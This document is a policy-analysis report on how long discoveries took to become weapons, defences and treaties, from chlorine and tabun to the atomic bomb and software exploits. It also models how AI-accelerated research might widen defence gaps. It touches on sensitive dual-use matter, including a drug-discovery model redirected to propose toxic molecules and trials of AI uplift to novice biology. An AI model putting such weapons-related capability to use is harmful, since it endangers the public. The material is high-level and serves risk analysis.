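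Project Hindsight found that researchers started work on an idea a median of a few days after having it, and an average of three to four weeks after. But the study covered only ideas that ended up in a weapon, so it would have missed any that waited years for funding and never got it.

The method was fairly reliable within those limits. When two teams separately studied the same torpedo, the team that examined more events found about 90 per cent of the events the other team had found.

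### TRACES and the 20-year window

Project Hindsight left out everything before 1945, so it could hardly find lags much longer than 20 years. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a reply called TRACES. TRACES followed five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, as far back as the 1850s.

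About 70 per cent of the events in TRACES were research with no practical aim, which peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. For magnetic ferrites, a material used in early computer memories, TRACES covers the period from work on crystals in 1895 to the first commercial use in the early 1950s.

| Years before the innovation | Research with no practical aim already done | Research with a practical aim already done |
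|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

By these figures, the median piece of research with no practical aim came about 25 years before the innovation. If the TRACES researchers had looked back only 20 years, they would have missed 70 per cent of this research.

A short window also lowers the average of the lags it captures. Suppose the true lags are spread evenly from zero to 40 years. Investigators who look back only 20 years will miss the longer half, and the lags they find will have a median of 10 years instead of 20. A measured median of nine years is therefore compatible with a true median about twice as long.

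The window is only part of the explanation. TRACES followed new kinds of product, while most of the military systems were improved versions of existing ones. A new missile needs less new science than the first video recorder did. The number of events in the military data also fell towards the early end of the window, which suggests that the teams had found most of the work specific to those systems. Each study also suited its sponsor, since the Defense Department wanted usable weapons and the foundation wanted to defend basic research.

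In a later army study, *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) traced 134 events behind a tank, a helicopter and two missiles. They noted that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory in the early twentieth century, but chose not to because it would have shown little about what made this tank better than the last one.

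Both starting points are legitimate. The short lag measures how soon a government can exploit a known principle, while the long one measures how long science takes to change warfare. Counting from the finding that made a weapon conceivable, as with fission in 1938, gives a figure closer to the short lag.

### Civilian research, and how armies learn

Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, uses a lag of about 20 years from science to technology, with decades more for the technology to spread around the world. Two kinds of evidence point to a lag of around 20 years. Economists have measured how long industries take to become more productive after the published research they draw on grows. Others have measured the time between scientific papers and the patents that cite them, directly or through a chain of other papers.

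Patent citations have the same weakness as the military studies, because they leave out papers that led to nothing. Productivity figures are better in this respect, since they reflect the results of all research, including research that proved useless.

Trozzo (1971), in *Productivity of Defense RDT&E*, tried something similar for weapons. He objected that most earlier work had examined only successes. He compared all American spending on developing aircraft and missiles with the number that entered service, and found that the number in any year depended on spending in that year and the previous three. This lag covers only the final stage, after a government has decided to pay. The atomic bomb took just under three years after it became a top priority, so its final stage was not unusually fast for a weapon, although the task was much harder.

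Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian, thought armies usually needed roughly a generation after getting a new weapon to fit it into their tactics and organisation. The tank matches his estimate well. Britain first used it in September 1916, and Germany showed what massed tanks could do with radios and air support in May 1940, almost 24 years later.

Radar and gas fit Dupuy's figure much less well. Fighter Command used radar effectively in 1940, five years after the first British test, and armies learned to combine gas with artillery within about three years of Ypres. Dupuy's figure is probably a fair guide to peacetime, when officers get little feedback, but too long for a major war. The delay before a weapon is used effectively also gives defenders some time that the defence gap does not include, as it did when the Germans failed to exploit their breach at Ypres.

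### The cases side by side

| Weapon or method | Starting date | Uptake lag | Defence gap | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1774, Scheele makes it | 141 years | about 2 months | −14.6 years |
| Tabun | 1936, Schrader makes it | 5 to 6 years | at least 13 years | about −14 years |
| Reading Enigma | late 1932, Rejewski's finding | weeks | 6 years, then overcome | no rule |
| Quantum codebreaking | 1994, Shor's algorithm | at least 32 years, still open | negative if the switch finishes first | no rule |
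| Bomber | not dated | not dated | nearly 25 years | no lasting rule |
| Radar | 1924, Breit and Tuve time echoes | 11 years | itself a defence | no general rule |
| Window | 1937, Jones suggests it | 6 years | about 5 weeks | no rule |
| Fibre-optic drones | not dated | not dated | over 2 years, still open | no rule |
| Atomic bomb | December 1938, fission | 6.6 years | 81 years, still open | 18.2 years |
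| Anthrax | 1876, Koch's paper | 39 years | −34 years for animals | 13 years for use, 60 for possession |
| Smallpox | known since antiquity | not dated | more than 150 years negative | negative for use |
| Secret software exploits | the day someone finds the flaw | 22 days (median) | 6.9 years (average) before disclosure | negative |
| WannaCry | not dated | not dated | −59 days to the patch, longer to install it | negative |

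Rules came before the weapon for chlorine, tabun, smallpox and software exploits. None of these rules stopped people from making the weapons, although the ban on gas may have helped restrain its use in the Second World War. The early rules on gas and germs banned only their use, and rules against possessing them came decades later.

Defences came first for anthrax, smallpox and WannaCry. Farmers and doctors wanted vaccines against natural disease, and the agency that found the flaw WannaCry exploited had reportedly warned Microsoft. Defenders in all three cases knew what to prepare for without waiting for an attack.

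The gap for the atomic bomb has never closed, and those for the newest drones have not closed yet.

### Was offence faster?

Six rows have both an uptake lag and a positive defence gap. Attackers took less time than defenders in four of them (tabun, Enigma, the atomic bomb and secret exploits), and defenders took less time in the other two (chlorine and Window). Counting anthrax and smallpox in the defenders' favour would give each side four cases.

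A score of four to two is very weak evidence that offence is generally faster, because a fair coin lands heads at least four times in six about 34 per cent of the time. The cases are also not independent, since five of the six come from the two world wars or the years around them, and the same few countries appear repeatedly.

The comparison is also a little unfair to defenders, because they cannot start until they know about the weapon. Secrecy accounts for most of the attackers' lead with Enigma and secret exploits. It explains less of the delay with tabun, because the Allies captured German shells in April 1945 and still needed about ten years to develop the first oxime drugs. However, they were no longer at war with a country that had nerve agents.

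The atomic bomb is the one clear case in which defenders knew what they faced, had decades and vast sums of money, and still failed. It deserves its prominence because the consequences are so large, but a single case is only limited evidence about weapons in general.

### Ideas that never became usable weapons

Failures are harder to collect than successes. Project Hindsight had no comparison group of unsuccessful research, partly because its director found failure extremely difficult to define. The Navaho missile never entered service, but work on it was among the most productive sources of technology for other missiles. The British "death ray" of 1935 was impossible, but the calculation that ruled it out led Arnold Wilkins to suggest radar.

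Radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are a clearer failure. In May 1941 an American scientific committee put them first on its list of military uses for fission and expected them before a bomb. The US Army tested prototypes in Utah after the war and gave up in the 1950s. Iraq tested one in 1987 and also abandoned it. As of 2026, 85 years after the committee's report, no army is known to have fielded one. The atomic bomb, which came from the same discovery, took 6.6 years.

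The hafnium bomb failed because the finding behind it did not hold up. Some hafnium nuclei can store a large amount of energy for years. In 1999 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, and his colleagues reported releasing some of it early with a dental X-ray machine. Enthusiasts imagined a very small and powerful bomb. Scientists from American national laboratories then tried much stronger X-rays and saw no such effect, but the Pentagon went on funding the idea for several years. A specialist who heard the original claim might well have thought a weapon conceivable, and it is obvious only in hindsight that 1999 does not belong in a table of discovery dates.

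The eight completed uptake lags in the comparison table have a median of about six years. Adding radiological weapons, the hafnium bomb and quantum codebreaking, none of which has yet produced a weapon, raises the median to 11. Also adding the V agents, a success that took three years, lowers it to about nine.

The choice among defensible dates matters just as much. One could count chlorine from Doughty's letter of 1862, tabun from the Berlin paper of 1932 and fission from Szilard's idea of 1933, and end the anthrax lag in 1940, the stricter date for a successful biological attack. The median lag then rises from six years to between 10 and 11, even with no failures added. An average this sensitive to the choice of cases and dates should not be used as a forecast. It is safer to conclude that lists of famous weapons make getting from discovery to weapon look faster and more certain than it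 usually is.

### Bans on weapons that hardly existed

The control gap has its own bias, because nobody can calculate it for a weapon that never appeared. The table can therefore include bans that came late or were broken, but not bans that stopped a weapon from ever appearing.

The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 might be such a success. It came into force in October 1978 and forbids states from using changes to the weather, oceans or earth as weapons against one another if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. No state has since been shown to have steered a hurricane or set off an earthquake against an enemy, but nobody has shown that any state could.

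A smaller version of the weapon did exist. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over supply routes in South-East Asia to lengthen the rainy season, with uncertain results. Counted from 1967, the control gap is 11 years. It is debatable whether the operation would have been serious enough to fall under the treaty.

Blinding lasers came closer to being used in battle. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the US Army was developing its own. Governments agreed on a ban in October 1995, and the US Army cancelled its programme that month. The ban took effect in July 1998, 38 years after the first laser. No army is known to have used lasers to blind soldiers on a large scale since then.

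This is better evidence that an early ban can help, because the weapon was feasible and two large countries had been working on it. But armies gave up little, since they kept lasers for finding ranges, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people, and already had many other ways to disable a soldier. The 1899 ban on gas was also easy to accept at the time, and governments broke it once trench warfare made gas look valuable, whereas the ban on blinding lasers has not faced a comparable test.

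### War, money, visibility and the size of the fix

War shortened the final step in turning chlorine into a weapon to seven months and brought the atomic bomb almost unlimited resources. Fear of war did much the same for British radar. But Rejewski broke Enigma in peacetime, and German chemists discovered tabun while looking for insecticides. War seems to matter most when a weapon needs factories, because governments at war will build them before they know whether they are worth the cost.

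More money speeds up development when engineers know what to build, but it did not solve missile defence. Trozzo estimated that $1.5 billion a year would have produced one new American aircraft annually around 1970, and that $1.8 billion would have produced two, though these estimates come from an exploratory model of a mature industry.

For defences, two other factors fit the record better: whether defenders could observe the weapon, and how much they had to make or replace.

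| | Small fix | Large fix |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders could observe the weapon | Y-Gerät, about zero; Window, 5 weeks; chlorine, 2 months | fibre-optic drones, over 2 years and open; bomber, nearly 25 years; atomic bomb, 81 years and open |
| Attackers kept it hidden | Enigma, 6 years; secret exploits, 6.9 years | tabun, at least 13 years |

Attackers can keep a method hidden longer than people expect. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955, in a passage that Clancy quotes, that attempts to separate secret military science from open science succeed for perhaps half a decade. Tabun and the breaking of Enigma both stayed secret longer than that.

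The pattern in the table is plausible, but it is easy to find a tidy pattern when sorting cases after seeing the results. All three quick answers came during a world war, so urgency may explain them as well as visibility does. Tabun is the only case in its cell. WannaCry fits the pattern poorly, because the exploit was public and the patch was ready, yet many owners were slow to install it. Classifying it as a large fix because of the number of computers would risk making "large" mean no more than "slow".

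Four factors, each present or absent, make 16 combinations. The comparison table has 13 rows, several from the same war, and most combinations have no case.

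## What faster research by AI would do to the lags

If AI had made every step in this history ten times faster, events would have happened in the same order, but the atomic bomb would have followed the discovery of fission by eight months, and the first treaty restricting nuclear tests would have followed the bomb by less than two years. AI is unlikely to speed up every step equally, because it can already do some research but little of the building, manufacturing and negotiating that took most of the time in the slower cases.

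The effect of faster research therefore depends on the weapon. If scientists had had instant answers to every scientific question, the atomic bomb might have arrived only a year and a half sooner, because government hesitation and construction took up the rest of the time. Someone writing a software exploit doesn't have to wait for a government to decide or for anything to be built, so faster research could shorten nearly the whole job.

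### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse imagine the discoveries, inventions and new ideas of the hundred years after 1925 arriving within ten years. Physicists would have discovered fission in mid-1926 and tested a bomb about 200 days later, in early 1927. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and people would have walked on the moon in mid-1929.

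Political crises would have been shortened just as much. The Cuban missile crisis would have ended after 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

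People can't think ten times faster, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also reverse the example, imagining that technology develops at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Officials would have less time to understand each new weapon and would make more mistakes.

Treaties would come later still if diplomats kept to their usual pace. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force 18 years after the first nuclear test. If that test had taken place in early 1927, the same delay would have brought the treaty into force in 1945, ten years after the imagined decade ended with the technology of 2025. This comparison is harsh, since frightened governments can legislate quickly. The United States passed its Atomic Energy Act about a year after the first test.

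### Why research effort might multiply

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI can do the work of human researchers, which they expect within twenty years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run such models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, the falling cost and growing computing power would let companies run 25 times as many copies of a model each year as the year before. If the copies did research as well as people do, total research effort would soon grow at roughly that rate.

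Discoveries increase more slowly than research effort, because the easiest ones are made first and people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's progress. Their cautious projection is a ten-million-fold increase. It assumes that companies stop making their training runs larger and that AI does not improve itself in a self-sustaining loop. They give such a loop a roughly even chance.

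Some research also needs equipment and experiments, so they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. That still leaves a 1,000-fold margin, but its size is misleading because the tenfold allowance for experiments is an assumption, and extra thinking cannot shorten a step that takes a fixed time. A vaccine trial that must wait for volunteers to fall ill would take about as long with a million AI researchers as with a thousand.

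MacAskill and Moorhouse give several answers to this. Researchers could replace some experiments with simulations, learn more from old data and run more experiments in parallel. AI could do so much thinking that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most informative experiments. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enough to make up a century's progress even if particle physics and medicine stood still.

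The last reply holds for progress as a whole but not for any particular weapon. A hundred years of progress in mathematics would matter a great deal to codebreakers but would not separate a gram of uranium-235. Uneven progress would therefore change which weapons arrived first as well as how soon.

### Experiments, factories and slow adoption

Even with faster research, a weapon that needs large plants would still take years to build until construction sped up too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that to happen once robots can build the factories that make more robots. Industrial output might then double every few years, or even every few months. But they describe today's general-purpose robots as very clumsy and expect that people will have to build the first good ones, so the change would start gradually.

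Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use them. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it made them much more productive, because their owners first had to redesign buildings, jobs and training. AI can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because, for safety, developers had to expand testing on real roads gradually.

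They make a similar point about research. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies will not allow many more of these just because AI has proposed them. Much of what organisations know is also not written down, so AI cannot simply read it.

Researchers disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such counts don't measure how much people use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after OpenAI released its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than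 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. These figures are compatible, since many people can use a tool occasionally.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, rejects both parts of the objection, denying that advanced AI would spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on AI progress. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can get round obstacles in the outside world by becoming more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, because regulations, habits and the need for experiments do not depend on a model's design. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

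Their argument is a weaker guide to weapons than to the economy. They deliberately leave out military AI, and their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), notes that an attacker can do harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. A criminal can use a new exploit without retraining a workforce, while a hospital may have to test a patch on dozens of machines. Slow adoption could therefore hold back defenders more than attackers and lengthen the defence gap.

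Even if AI made research faster, a state that wanted a weapon on the scale of the atomic bomb would still have to reorganise part of its industry, which would slow it down.

### How much of the bomb's timeline was research

The calculations in this part and the next are this report's own. They use round numbers and show which assumptions matter, not what will happen.

Ord divides the path to the bomb into half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. If the first half-year was all research, the years of minor commitment were all hesitation, and the last three years were one of research and two of construction, research would have taken 1.5 of the 6.5 years. Making it ten times faster would have saved 1.35 years.

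| What becomes faster | Research (years) | Hesitation (years) | Construction (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Research, ten times | 0.15 | 3 | 2 | 5.15 |
| Research, ten times; construction, twice | 0.15 | 3 | 1 | 4.15 |
| Research, ten times; decisions, twice | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| Everything, ten times | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.65 |

If research alone had gone ten times faster, the bomb would have taken about 5.2 years, eight times as long as if every stage had gone ten times faster. Halving the hesitation would have saved 1.5 years, slightly more than the faster research.

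The split between research and hesitation is debatable, because Enrico Fermi's team was testing uranium and graphite during the three years of minor commitment. If half of that time counts as research, making research ten times faster would cut the lag to 3.8 years instead of 5.2.

Research could also have shortened the other steps. Governments hesitated partly because physicists thought a bomb would need tons of uranium. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls showed that it might not, but this was 14 months after the discovery of fission. An AI system that made the same calculation within days might have persuaded a government earlier. Better knowledge can also remove the need for a scarce material. German physicists depended on heavy water from Norway because they had wrongly given up on graphite.

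Even so, a good estimate did not guarantee action. The British committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but the American programme did not get top priority until 14 months later. Faster research produces such reports sooner, but officials still have to read them and find the money.

The same speed-up would shorten the lags for other weapons by different amounts. RAND found that a typical exploit took 22 days to write. If nearly all of that is research, a tenfold speed-up would cut it to about two days, while system owners who take six weeks to install patches might still take that long. For tabun, as for the atomic bomb, faster research would have saved a smaller share of the time, because most of the five to six years after its discovery were spent on manufacturing.

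### When weapons speed up more than defences

Suppose engineers begin work on a defence on the day of the discovery and need eight years, while the weapon takes 6.5 years. The defence gap, the time people go unprotected, is 1.5 years. If AI made the whole weapon programme ten times faster and the defence twice as fast, the weapon would take 0.65 years and the defence four, so the gap would more than double to 3.35 years.

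The defence would have to become about 3.7 times faster to keep the gap at 1.5 years, and more than 12 times faster to close it.

This example depends on the whole weapon programme speeding up tenfold. If only the research speeds up, and the weapon takes 5.15 years as in the bomb example, a defence that takes four years is ready more than a year before the weapon. The gap between weapon and defence grows most when the weapon needs little besides research and the defence needs factories, trials or installation by millions of people.

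Most of the defenders in this history started work some time after the scientific discovery. The British, for example, began work on gas hoods after the attack at Ypres, and on jamming the German bombing beams after finding them. In such cases the defence gap is the time it takes to develop the defence. The weapon's earlier arrival does not lengthen that gap, and any help AI gives the defenders shortens it.

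But defenders may then face more weapons at once that they cannot yet counter. The average number of such weapons is the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time it takes to counter each one. If a new weapon appears every ten years and takes eight years to counter, the average is 0.8. If one appears every year and takes four years to counter, the average is four, which is five times as many.

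The true number could be higher, because the calculation assumes that defenders can work on all four weapons as quickly as on one. If the same engineers, laboratories or officials have to deal with every new weapon, they will have to finish with one before starting on the next. Open-source maintainers had this problem in 2026, when AI was finding flaws about seven times as fast as maintainers were known to be patching them.

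It could also be lower. Some defences work against many weapons, as charcoal filters did against many gases, so not every new weapon would need a new defence.

### What AI had shortened by late 2026

AI has sped up the search for dangerous molecules, but that step was often already short. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a company's drug-discovery model, which normally avoided toxic molecules. When the researchers set it to search for toxic molecules instead, it proposed 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including some known nerve agents.

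The researchers made none of the molecules, and a computer's prediction of toxicity may be wrong. A list of candidates would not have brought tabun into production much sooner, because manufacturing was the slow part. Such a list might matter more to a government that already has a factory and wants a substance that evades existing detectors or resists existing treatments.

Mathematics is a better example of a step that AI can shorten from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI went much further in October 2026 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the others could contain errors.

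Among weapons, such results could affect codebreaking most directly. Marian Rejewski needed only weeks to go from his finding about the repeated key to reading Enigma, and a modern equivalent might need no new hardware. Nobody has proved that the new quantum-resistant ciphers are secure, so faster mathematics could expose weaknesses before the world has finished switching to them. It could also help cryptographers find weaknesses first, or prove that certain weaknesses do not exist.

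AI companies also measure how much AI helps with their own research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully had needed human intervention.

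These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May. Suppose writing code used to take 40 per cent of researchers' time and AI has removed four-fifths of that. The same research would then take 68 per cent of the time it did before, 60 for other work and 8 for code, so it would go about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress, which is consistent with this calculation, and even a doubling would be far short of a tenfold increase.

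The companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, and their measures are new. But the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent took six months, so the lack of a doubling in 2026 is weak evidence about 2028. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or, if AI begins to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically.

Laboratory biology is harder to speed up, because people have to do much of the work by hand. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Clancy describes an early study of this risk, a 2023 paper that showed how a language model could tutor would-be attackers, and notes that critics faulted it for not comparing the model with an ordinary search engine.

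*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) later made that comparison in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked on a series of practical tasks. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. The main measure was the share who completed the core tasks. This was 5.2 per cent in the AI group and 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, so the trial found no benefit from AI.

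The percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain these differences. The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models was known by October 2026. The result is good evidence that AI did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but it provides little evidence on whether AI helps trained biologists, who already have the manual skills.

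So far, AI has helped most with the steps that a computer can carry out and check on its own. There is much less evidence that it helps with manufacturing, trials and construction, which account for most of the uptake lag for tabun and much of it for the atomic bomb.

### Building defences first

One remedy is to speed up defences more than weapons, or to start work on defences sooner. In the example above with the 3.35-year gap, starting the defence 3.35 years earlier would close the gap without speeding up any of the work.

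In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggests planning around an "adaptation buffer", the time between a leading model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Project Glasswing, which gave software companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, was an attempt to use such a buffer.

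The buffer may be too short to prepare a defence. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on the best models can give defenders a few months at most. A well-organised company can patch its software in that time. But repairing DNA screening software took ten months, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took almost eleven to develop and approve, even with urgent work and generous funding. For threats of this kind, defenders would have to start before anyone had demonstrated the dangerous ability.

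Defenders can prepare before an attack when the defence does not depend on the attack's details. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest installing ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect new pathogens. Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, and want payments for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. They also recommend better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who do not use AI.

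The main objection is that governments are bad at putting these defences in place. A president may be able to restrict one company's product with a single order, but these defences need laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour this approach, admit that the American government has a poor record with it. The plan for vaccines within 100 days has the same weakness, since several governments cut its funding within five years of endorsing the goal.

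John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". Research on how a virus evades vaccines, for example, might help either attackers or defenders. Von Neumann thought any separation would break down within about a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years of developing the safer technologies first could be valuable if powerful AI is coming soon.

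### Slowing AI development

If laws and factories take just as long however fast AI makes research, slowing AI gives them time to catch up. In the earlier example, AI sped up the weapon's development tenfold and the defence's twofold. If slower AI sped up the weapon's development only fivefold and the defence's still twofold, the weapon would take 1.3 years, and the gap would fall from 3.35 years to 2.7.

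But defenders use AI too. If the slowdown also cuts their speed-up from 2 times to 1.5 times, the defence takes 5.3 years and the gap grows to about four years. Slowing AI helps in this example only if it holds back attackers much more than defenders. By the same calculation, slowing AI helps more when the defence is a treaty or a building programme, since AI does little to speed up either.

The usual objection to controls on the spread of AI is that they would be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons spread slowly largely because bomb material is hard to make, and even then governments needed inspectors, treaties and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict models that anyone can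 download and perhaps license each new release. As computing became cheaper, the restrictions would have to cover more and more developers.

Controlling AI is somewhat like controlling uranium, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make. Governments could therefore slow the leading companies more easily than they could stop others from copying them later. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. They think voluntary tests before a model's release could also give defenders more time, if governments ran them well.

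But they warn that controls on knowledge have a poor record. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Tight limits on AI could likewise delay good uses while giving only temporary protection from bad ones.

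Relying on a delay is also risky. If governments neglect other defences because of it, a single discovery that makes powerful models cheap to train could leave everyone exposed at once.

### Hurrying through the dangerous period

The opposite proposal is to speed up science. Clancy uses "time of perils" for a period in which biology has made engineered pandemics possible but has not yet made people safe from them. If better science eventually ends that period, faster science might reduce the total risk by ending it sooner.

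Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020). As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and survival becomes worth more by comparison, so they spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous for a while, but it also brings heavy spending on safety sooner. Clancy cites some evidence that rich countries are already shifting their spending toward safety. Health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

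Faster progress reduces the total risk of catastrophe only if it shortens the period of danger by a larger factor than it raises the annual risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year for 50 years, the total risk is about 39 per cent. If faster progress doubles the annual risk but shortens the period to 20 years, the total falls to 33 per cent. If it shortens the period only to 30 years, the total rises to 45 per cent.

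The main objection is that faster research would bring new dangers forward at once, while the dangerous period ends only when people have made and distributed the defences and governments have passed the laws. If those steps stay slow, faster research raises the annual risk without shortening the period much. Money does not guarantee safety either, as decades of American spending on missile defence show.

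Forecasters disagree on how dangerous the period is. Clancy relies on a 2022 tournament in which 170 people discussed such risks. Half were specialists and half were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The participants estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate of the chance by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
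|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The two groups differed far more about human extinction. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. He finds that the benefits of faster science outweigh the harm on either group's figures if only ordinary deaths count. Counting extinction as well can reverse that result on the specialists' figures. In one version of his model, it does so if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' view.

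His model concerns public funding of science, so it does not settle how fast companies should develop AI. The tournament took place before ChatGPT's release, and its participants may have underestimated how soon AI would affect biology.

The forecasts also bear on whether there is a safer period worth reaching sooner. The specialists' estimate rises by about 0.34 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, then by only about 0.05 points a year up to 2100. Subtracting medians is rough, but it suggests that many specialists expected the danger to peak and then decline. The superforecasters' estimate rises by about 0.06 points a year before 2050 and 0.05 afterwards. By their figures, the annual risk is much lower but hardly falls, so there would be little to gain from reaching 2050 sooner.
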